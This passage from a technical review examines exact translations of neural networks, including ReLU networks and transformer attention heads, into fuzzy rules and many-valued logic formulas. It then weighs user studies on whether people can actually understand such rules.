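
Some of the survey's other suggestions would make rules harder to read. One is to replace linear consequents with support vector regression, which can fit a complicated function inside each rule's region.

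### Growth with the number of inputs

Wu and colleagues also warn in their survey that interpretability, which they call a well-known advantage of fuzzy systems, decreases as the number of rules grows and when each input activates too many of them. A full grid with three sets on each of ten inputs has 3^10 = 59,049 rules, which contain 590,490 conditions and, if the consequents are linear, another 649,539 coefficients. If the sets are Gaussian, every rule fires at least slightly for every input, because Gaussian sets never reach a grade of exactly 0.

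Grouping the data into clusters and writing one rule per cluster avoids the grid, but the clusters become less reliable as inputs are added, and each rule still has a condition for every input. *SoftTri* (2026), which introduces a smooth version of triangular fuzzy sets, still uses a grid.

Despite their equivalence results, Wu and colleagues describe deep learning models as essentially black boxes and suggest generating fuzzy rules as an additional way to explain them.

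### Logic formulas from ReLU networks

Deep networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), have an exact translation into Łukasiewicz logic, a version of propositional logic with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The result is a single formula instead of a list of rules with firing strengths and consequents. Its three operations are:

- "not": ¬x = 1 − x
- "or": x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)
- "and": x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

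McNaughton proved in 1951 that such formulas compute exactly the continuous functions from inputs between 0 and 1 to outputs between 0 and 1 that consist of linear pieces with integer coefficients. ReLU networks with integer weights compute functions of this kind if their inputs and outputs stay in that range. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that builds a network's formula layer by layer.

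One of their examples is a network that computes max(0, 2x) − 2·max(0, 2x − 1). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Replace each ReLU unit with one or more units whose output is also capped at 1. Here the capped units compute 2x and 2x − 1, and the output is the first minus the second.
2. Translate each capped unit. The first is x ⊕ x, the second is x ⊙ x, and subtracting b from a is a ⊙ ¬b.
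3. Substitute the formulas into one another, which gives (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x).

At x = 0.8 the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0.6, so the formula gives 0.4, as the network does.

In words, the formula is "(x or x) and not (x and x)". In ordinary logic this reduces to "x and not x", a contradiction. In Łukasiewicz logic it is completely true when x is 0.5 and means roughly "x is about one half". The formula repeats x to express a weight of 2, so a reader who relies on the everyday meanings of "and" and "or" will misread it. These connectives are standard in fuzzy logic, but here they do arithmetic, much as interactive-or does in the 1997 rules.

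The algorithm also handles rational and real weights by adding operations that divide a degree of truth or multiply it by a constant. For example, a capped unit that computes 0.71x_1 − 2x_2 becomes (0.71x_1) ⊙ ¬(x_2 ⊕ x_2). The method therefore applies to trained networks, whose weights are rarely integers, but the formula in this example still contains the original weight 0.71.

Formulas can become very long. Zhang and Bölcskei measure length by counting how often variables occur. If the absolute values of a unit's integer weights add up to m, their method gives a formula no longer than 2^m − 1. For weights of 3, −4 and 5, m is 12 and the limit is 4,095.

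A deep network can have a much shorter formula than a network with one hidden layer that computes the same function. For example, applying the rise-and-fall function above s times in a row produces a sawtooth with 2^s linear pieces. The deep network that does this gives a formula of length 4^s, or 1,024 for s = 5. A network with one hidden layer can compute the same sawtooth, but the length of its formula grows like 2^(2^(s+1)), which for s = 5 is 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

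Zhang and Bölcskei also generated random formulas, built deep networks from them and ran the algorithm on the networks. The extracted formulas were almost as short as the originals. This is encouraging for networks that already contain a short formula, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network will contain one.

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) proved in a second paper, *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, that two such networks, excluding certain degenerate ones, compute the same function exactly when the axioms of the logic can turn one formula into the other. Someone with an unreadable formula can therefore use the axioms to look for a shorter one. No known fast method always works, because even checking whether a formula is true for every input is coNP-complete.

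Preto and Finger (2026), in *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, avoid the rapid growth in formula length by naming intermediate results. In the sawtooth example, one could define y_1 as (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), then y_2 as the same formula with y_1 in place of x, and so on. Five levels then need five short definitions instead of one formula of length 1,024.

Preto and Finger also replace the first step of the earlier algorithm, which would turn a ReLU unit whose output can reach 40.5 into 41 capped units. They instead divide the unit's output by 40.5 and multiply the weights in the next layer by 40.5, which keeps the number of units the same. The total size of the formulas then grows only polynomially with the size of the network. On randomly generated networks with up to 500 hidden units, their program took less than five seconds on average. It rounds some weights to simpler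 fractions, so its output can differ slightly from the exact translation in the theorem.

Nothing ensures that the intermediate variables mean anything to a reader, which is also true of the chained rules in the 2002 revision that fits the rules to the range of the inputs. Preto and Finger acknowledge that people may not be able to interpret large formulas. They see a more immediate use in verification, where a program can check, without anyone reading the formulas, that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer, for example.

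Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, removed the restriction that every value must lie between 0 and 1. They proved that ReLU networks with rational weights, once their values are rescaled to that range, have the same expressive power as Rational Pavelka logic. This logic adds a constant for each rational degree of truth to Łukasiewicz logic. They connect those constants with the network's weights and biases, so the numbers reappear in this translation too.

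### Attention as one rule per token

A transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an attention head, one of its components, each token j has a key k_j and a value v_j, and the current token has a query q. All three are lists of numbers that the network computes from the text. The head outputs a weighted average of the values, in which v_j has the weight

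exp(q·k_j/√d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i/√d)

where q·k_j is the sum of the products of matching entries and d is the number of entries in a key. The squared distance between the query and a key is

‖q − k_j‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k_j‖² − 2q·k_j

If all keys have the same length, meaning that ‖k_j‖ is the same for every token, the first two terms do not depend on j. Solving for q·k_j and cancelling the common factor turns the weight into

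exp(−‖q − k_j‖²/(2√d)) / Σ_i exp(−‖q − k_i‖²/(2√d))

This is a normalised radial-basis network with the keys as centres, the values as output weights and s² = 2√d. By Jang and Sun's theorem, each token gives one fuzzy rule: "if q_1 is about k_j1 and … and q_d is about k_jd, then the output is v_j".

Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues give the first part of this derivation in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026), for keys and queries of length 1. *Transformer with Fourier Integral Attentions* (2022) had already done so for normalised keys. Santos and colleagues describe attention as Gaussian kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts a value by averaging nearby data points, and do not mention fuzzy rules. A length of 1 would make the rules barely selective, because with d = 64 the largest weight could be at most 1.28 times the smallest. But the derivation requires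 only that the keys all have the same length, which can be greater than 1.

The attention formula allows keys of different lengths. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) restores the match by giving each key an extra weight proportional to exp(‖k_j‖²/(2√d)). In the fuzzy version, this becomes a weight on the rule, which can outweigh how well a query meets the rule's conditions. Suppose d is 64 and two keys point in the same direction, with lengths 8 and 10. A query identical to the shorter key meets that rule's conditions perfectly, but the longer key's rule still gets 7.4 times as much total weight.

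When a model processes "it" in "the cat slept because it was tired", the rule for "cat" might have 70 percent of the total firing strength in one attention head. This shows where most of that head's output came from, but the percentage is the same as the attention weight, which is available without interpreting the head as a set of rules.

The rest of the rule is harder to use. Its conditions concern the entries of a query, which have no names, and its consequent is another list of unnamed numbers. The individual conditions are also arbitrary, because rotating all the keys and queries together can change "q_1 is about 0.7" to "q_1 is about −0.2" without changing any distance or weight. The rules also change with the text, because the keys do, and a passage of 1,000 tokens can give a single head 1,000 rules with 64 conditions each. None of these rules explains how the network computed the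 keys and queries, or what later layers do with the output.

Sparse attention, which gives many tokens a weight of exactly 0, would leave fewer rules to read. Santos and colleagues show that one version, again with keys and queries of length 1, weights each token in proportion to max(0, 1 − ‖q − k_j‖²/h²), where h is a width. Because this function is not Gaussian, it does not split into conditions joined by the product, but it does split into conditions joined by the Łukasiewicz "and", ⊙. If "q_i is about k_ji" is true to degree max(0, 1 − (q_i − k_ji)²/h²), combining the d conditions with ⊙ gives exactly this function. For h = 1, a token's rule fires only if its key is within 60 degrees of the query, so a reader can ignore the other rules for that query without changing the result.

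### New networks with fuzzy parts

Several recent papers connect fuzzy systems with modern networks by designing new networks rather than translating existing ones into fuzzy systems. *FISformer* (2026) forecasts time series using a fuzzy inference system in place of attention. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) builds networks from which readable rules of Łukasiewicz logic can be extracted.

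*KANFIS* starts from Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, and reinterprets the curves as membership functions. Membership grades must lie between 0 and 1, but the curves in an ordinary Kolmogorov-Arnold network can take any value, so relabelling the curves of a trained network would not be enough to turn it into fuzzy rules.

*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) makes a very small change to an attention head by passing each entry of its values through a sigmoid, so that the entry can serve as the degree to which some feature is present at a token. The head has the same parameters as a conventional one but computes a different function. Someone must still identify each feature by looking at the contexts that bring its entry close to 1.

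In *A Fuzzy Logic-based Approach to Predict Human Interaction by Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy*, Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2024) compared the formulas for attention and TSK firing strengths term by term before designing their own layer. One difference they list is that attention has a key for every token, while a TSK system has a fixed number of rules. Their layer learns centres that stay the same for every input, so a reader has to study them only once.

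They used it to predict from brain signals whether two people were holding hands, and report better performance than with ordinary attention. To interpret a rule, they convert its centre back into a pattern of brain activity by inverting the matrix that produces the queries. If that matrix has no inverse, they use an approximate one, and the resulting pattern may be only one of many that satisfy the rule equally well.

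## How the rule bases compare and whether people can understand them

The exact translations of a sigmoid network all compute the same function, so none is more accurate than another. They differ in how many rules and conditions they contain, and in how much of the network each condition covers. The table compares them for a network with n inputs, m hidden units and one output. For the breast-cancer network from 2002, n was nine and m was two.

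| Translation | Rules | Conditions | n = 9, m = 2 | n = 10, m = 20 | Network parameters in each condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, sums left whole | m | m | 2 | 20 | n + 1 |
| 1997 and 2002, sums split by input | m | m·n | 18 | 200 | 1 |
| All-permutations rules | 2^m | m·2^m | 8 | 20,971,520 | n + 1 |
| All-permutations rules, sums split by input | 2^m | n·2^m | 36 | 10,485,760 | m |
| 2006, similarities | 2 | 2m | 4 | 40 | n + 2 |
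| 2006, sign of the score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | all m(n + 2) + 1 |

The parameters are the network's weights and biases. Both 2006 translations apply only to networks that sort inputs into two classes. Mantas and colleagues give the count of 2m for the similarity rules, but each rule in their examples also has a condition for the output bias, which raises the totals to 6 and 42.

### The same weights under fewer labels

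The translations with the fewest conditions have the most network parameters in each condition. The breast-cancer network has 23 parameters. In its 2002 rules, the condition "clump thickness is greater than approximately a_1" contains one of them. In the all-permutations rules, "z_1 is high" contains ten (nine input weights and a bias). A similarity condition contains the same ten plus an output weight, and the condition "h(x) is positive" contains all 23.

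A short rule base therefore doesn't save the reader any arithmetic. Working out one patient's result by hand takes at least 18 multiplications of a score by a weight, whichever translation the reader uses. The similarity rules take some extra work because the reader also has to rescale the nine scores.

Counting conditions can also make a rule base seem harder to understand than it is. The all-permutations rules for twenty hidden units contain nearly 21 million conditions, but these involve only twenty different sums. Someone who has worked out those sums knows the degree to which every condition holds. The hard parts are combining a million rules and knowing what the sums mean.

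### The criteria of Andrews, Diederich and Tickle

Many researchers judge extracted rules by a scheme that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in a survey in 1995. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe its five dimensions:

- Expressive power: the form of the rules, such as true-or-false rules or fuzzy ones.
- Translucency: how far the method looks inside the network. A decompositional method works unit by unit, a pedagogical method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, and an eclectic method combines the two.
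- Portability: whether the method works on any network or requires a special design or training procedure.
- Quality: the accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility of the rules.
- Complexity: how much computation the extraction takes.

By these definitions, the translations with one rule per hidden unit are decompositional, while Hayashi and Buckley's lookup table is pedagogical. Jin and Sendhoff's penalty scores poorly on portability because it requires retraining the network.

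Decompositional methods that extract ordinary, true-or-false rules assume that each unit's output takes only a few values, such as 0 and 1. If a unit often outputs 0.4, rounding it to 0 introduces an error. A fuzzy rule can fire to degree 0.4, so fuzzy translations can be exact where ordinary rules have to approximate.

Accuracy compares the rules' answers with the true answers, and fidelity compares them with the network's answers. An exact translation has perfect fidelity by definition, so the fuzzy rules for the breast-cancer network make the same seven mistakes on the training cases as the network. Researchers have to estimate an approximate method's fidelity from a sample of inputs, whereas a proof of equivalence covers every input.

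But fidelity describes how closely the rules match the network when a computer runs them. A person who follows their wording can get a different answer. The 2006 rules for diabetes agree with the network on every input, yet a reader who took their two similarity thresholds literally would put some inputs in the wrong class.

Consistency concerns whether the rules give similar predictions after the network is trained again. It, too, reveals little about the text of the rules. The humidifier unit from the 1997 translation gave this rule:

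- If the temperature is greater than approximately 1.1 i-or the humidity is not greater than approximately 2.2, then the output is 60 percent.

Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), another training run could reverse the signs of the unit's weights and make up for it with an output bias of 60. The rules would then be:

- If true, then the output is 60 percent.
- If the temperature is not greater than approximately 1.1 i-or the humidity is greater than approximately 2.2, then the output is −60 percent.

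Both versions give 43.9 percent when temperature and humidity are both 1. They also give the same output for every other input, even though every condition in one is the negation of a condition in the other.

### What a count of conditions misses

Mantas and colleagues compared their similarity rules with the 1997 rules and the all-permutations rules on expressive power, fidelity and comprehensibility. All three translations are exact and have constant consequents, so the comparison depended on comprehensibility. They measured this by the number of rules and conditions per rule, and their own method scored best.

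Counting rules and conditions measures only the complexity of the rules. Specialists in fuzzy systems have developed broader measures, which the overview *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* classifies along two axes. According to *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (2026), one axis separates complexity from meaning and the other separates the rules from the fuzzy sets.

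The complexity of the sets depends on how many a reader has to learn. The 1997 translation of a network with twenty hidden units has twenty different sets for each input, because each unit has its own weights. Whether those sets have a clear meaning depends instead on conditions like the ones Jin and Sendhoff tried to enforce. The desalination paper criticises an earlier study for not checking whether tuning the fuzzy sets had spoiled their meaning, and notes that little research exists on how to preserve that meaning.

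Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, give an example of how much labels can matter. Paulheim had asked people to rate rules that predict the quality of life in cities. They gave high ratings to the rule that a city which has hosted the Summer Olympics has a high quality of life, but low ratings to a rule that required at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. Both rules separated the cities well and are easy to apply. The low-rated rule is longer by one condition, which may have played a part, but its odd choice of facts seems a likelier reason.

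The connective can also make a rule hard to understand. In a doctoral thesis on how cognitive biases affect the reading of rules, Kliegr found limited evidence that people misunderstand even "and". In their experiments, Fürnkranz and colleagues kept the word but added that a case "falls into all of the following groups simultaneously". If readers need this much help with "and", they would need much more with interactive-or and the rescaled operator of 2002.

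Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025) write in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* that fuzzy classifiers have had difficulty spreading beyond specialist circles, partly because users sometimes do not know fuzzy logic and partly because the fuzzy sets can be hard to interpret. They propose converting fuzzy rules into ordinary rules with sharp boundaries. A neural network already translated into fuzzy rules would then be translated a second time.

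Fürnkranz and colleagues define one model as more comprehensible than another for a given task if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. They distinguish comprehensibility from justifiability, which is agreement with what the user already knows, and from plausibility, which is how likely the user is to accept the model. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but not justifiable.

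By this definition, fuzzy rules could be less comprehensible than the weights. For example, the wording of the 2002 rules for XOR does not show how strongly each rule fires, while a reader with the weights, the formula and a calculator would get the right answer. To find out which is generally easier to understand, researchers would have to give some people the rules and others the weights, and count their mistakes.

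### Experiments with tables, trees and ordinary rules

Neither Castro and colleagues (2002) nor Mantas and colleagues (2006) reported a test with readers. Other researchers have tested how well people use simpler kinds of rules.

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked people to solve problems using classification models presented as decision tables, binary decision trees, propositional rules or oblique rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each, and a binary decision tree leads to an outcome through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each condition in a propositional rule tests one input, while each condition in an oblique rule tests a weighted sum of inputs. The researchers measured participants' accuracy, response time and confidence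 in their answers. Decision tables did significantly better on all three measures, and participants also voted them the easiest to use.

The result has mixed implications for the all-permutations rules. With two hidden units, they fit naturally into a four-row decision table, with one row for each combination of high and low. But each condition concerns a weighted sum, as in an oblique rule. The reader also has to average the answers from all four rows, because each applies to some degree, whereas in an ordinary decision table only one row applies and the reader can take the answer from it.

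How much of a model a person has to use for one answer may matter more than the model's total size. Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, analysed 69 people's answers to 98 questions about decision trees. Difficulty depended most on how deep into the tree a person had to go to answer the question. A large tree can therefore be easy to use if most answers lie near the top. The exact fuzzy translations lack this advantage because a sigmoid curve never reaches 0, so every rule affects every output at least slightly.

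People can use a fair number of ordinary rules. *RuleMatrix* (2018) presents an interactive display for rules extracted from a trained model. Nine people aged 22 to 30 used it to answer questions about a list of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions. They completed 12 tasks in just under 15 minutes on average and were usually correct, though they took longer when they had to compare several rules and inputs. The list had between 20 and 60 conditions, and the rules for the breast-cancer network have 18, so the number of conditions alone does not make those rules unusable. However, the experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the display.

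*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reports an experiment in which the layout of the rules strongly affected how quickly people read them but had little effect on accuracy. The researchers who derived fuzzy translations printed their rules as text or formulas, so a better layout might help people read them somewhat faster.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people prefer shorter rules. They used 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair had a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. Online workers, who earned seven US cents per judgement, rated which rule was more plausible on a five-point scale. Across the whole series of experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements. The results gave no evidence that people prefer shorter rules, and in two of the four topics people preferred the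 longer ones.

This suggests that brevity does not measure everything a reader wants. It does not show that longer rules are easier to use, because the participants judged how believable the rules sounded and did not apply them. The researchers also chose topics in which participants could understand a rule but could not reliably tell whether it was true. A doctor reading rules about cell samples would be better able to judge whether they are true.

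### Experiments with fuzzy rules

Many studies have claimed that a fuzzy system with fewer rules is easier to interpret. According to *Interpretability and complexity of design in the creation of fuzzy logic systems*, none of those studies had considered people's point of view. The paper's survey of 25 experienced designers of fuzzy systems produced diverse answers.

An earlier online poll had a similar result. Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009), in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, used it to evaluate the most common numerical measures of interpretability. The answers differed enormously, although some types of user had similar views. The researchers concluded that no single number would be widely accepted, and that a measure has to adapt to the problem and the user.

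Size is still somewhat useful as a guide. *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations* describes two experiments on explanations of what would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. Some explanations used words for fuzzy sets and others gave precise numbers. An automatic estimate of each explanation's complexity correlated well with how informative, relevant and readable participants found it.

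These studies asked for opinions, but Fernández, Gámez and colleagues (2024) measured performance in *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations*. They asked 26 people to spot the mistakes of a fuzzy decision tree that sorts beers into eight styles by colour, bitterness and strength. The fuzzy sets had familiar names, and experts had defined them in advance. For example, a beer with a colour value of 10 is "straw" to degree 0.41 and "amber" to degree 0.59.

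Half of the participants saw an ordinary explanation, which named the properties that had led to the classification. The other half also learned which of these properties were usual for that style. The researchers expected the second group to be more accurate and faster. This group detected errors more accurately but took longer.

Fuzzy rules with good labels can therefore help people check a classifier, especially if they also know what is normal for each class. But both groups received fuzzy explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether these work better than other kinds. The researchers also recruited people with a background in fuzzy systems, through the mailing lists of specialist societies. The classifier had only three inputs and 13 fuzzy sets, shared among all its rules, while the 2002 rules for breast cancer have nine inputs and 18 unshared sets.

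*How to Evaluate Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries and Fuzzy Association Rules?* (Kaczmarek-Majer, Daňková and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study that derived fuzzy rules and verbal summaries from the voices of patients with bipolar disorder or depression. Of the people who assessed them, 75 percent agreed that they addressed important aspects of the clinical problem, and 91.7 percent agreed that more such interpretations would help psychiatrists in daily care. The assessors were more critical of the clarity of the statements and the evidence for them. The percentages match 9 and 11 people out of 12, so the group may have been very small. Agreeing that the interpretations would be useful also doesn't show that the assessors understood them.

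None of these experiments compared a network's weights with its equivalent fuzzy rules. The evidence suggests that people can use short rules with familiar labels, and that format and background information affect how well they do. It gives little reason to expect that people can use rules whose labels and connectives come directly from a network's weights.

### Uses that do not depend on readers

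An exact translation can be valuable even if nobody reads the rules, partly because any theorem about the network also applies to the rules. For example, Cybenko's approximation theorem for sigmoid networks also holds for the fuzzy systems of 1997, without a separate proof. Wu and colleagues used such connections to apply training methods from one field in another.

Exact rules also allow reliable checks. Suppose a doctor wants to confirm that thicker clumps never lower a network's score for cancer. With the 1997 and 2002 rules, the doctor can be certain of this, without calculating any firing strengths, if the condition on clump thickness appears without "not" in every rule with a positive consequent and with "not" in every rule with a negative one. No hidden unit then lowers the score as thickness increases.

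Such checks matter to experts. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite work by Pazzani and others in which experts found rules more acceptable if each input affected the prediction in the expected direction. Rules that only approximate a network could not establish whether the network meets this condition, because an input might not affect the network's prediction that way in the few cases where the two disagree.

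However, the check is inconclusive if the signs disagree, which becomes more likely as the number of hidden units grows. If the signs were random, they would all agree for half of the inputs in a network with two hidden units, but for only about one input in 500,000 in a network with twenty. An engineer could also do the same check on the signs of the weights, so the rules mainly make it available to people who do not work with networks.

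Experts can also use the equivalence to put their knowledge into a network, as Kolman and Margaliot did when they designed networks from rules. The labels cause less trouble in this direction, because the person who writes the rules chooses them and knows what they mean. Amel (2019), in *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning*, makes a related point about logical models in general, which offer more opportunities than numerical ones to guide learning with prior knowledge. (Amel is the pen name of a French working group.)

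*Generating trustworthy explanations with a language model enriched by fuzzy rule-based systems* (2025) describes software in which a language model uses fuzzy rules to write explanations. In tests on heart disease, the researchers found statistically significant differences in how often the model's output contained made-up information, which they took as a sign of good faithfulness to the rules. The explanations were also shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Readers see ordinary prose and may never see the rules. The same approach might work for rules extracted from a network, but the language model would have to describe conditions like "sepal width is not greater than approximately 137.5" in a sensible way.

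### The place of these results in recent reviews

El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on extracting rules from networks like those in the equivalence results. They found that work on the topic surged in the 1990s, declined, and then revived as interest in explaining neural networks returned. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers. The review covers only rules with sharp boundaries and leaves fuzzy rules to future work, so its main comparison excludes the exact fuzzy translations.

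The review lists fuzzy rules among its rule types and describes them as "expressed in linguistic concepts", such as "if X is high and Y is low then class 1". The all-permutations rules have this form, except that X and Y are weighted sums. The 1997 rules, which use numerical thresholds and a special operator, fit the description less well. The review still defines comprehensibility by the number of rules and their length, much as Mantas and colleagues did in 2006.

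In a broader survey of how rules and networks relate, Amel notes that neural networks structurally resemble systems that reason with uncertain rules, and says that logical models are easy to interpret but cope badly with noisy data. Fürnkranz and colleagues object to this kind of assumption about interpretability. In their view, many researchers who convert networks into rules take it for granted that people will understand the result.
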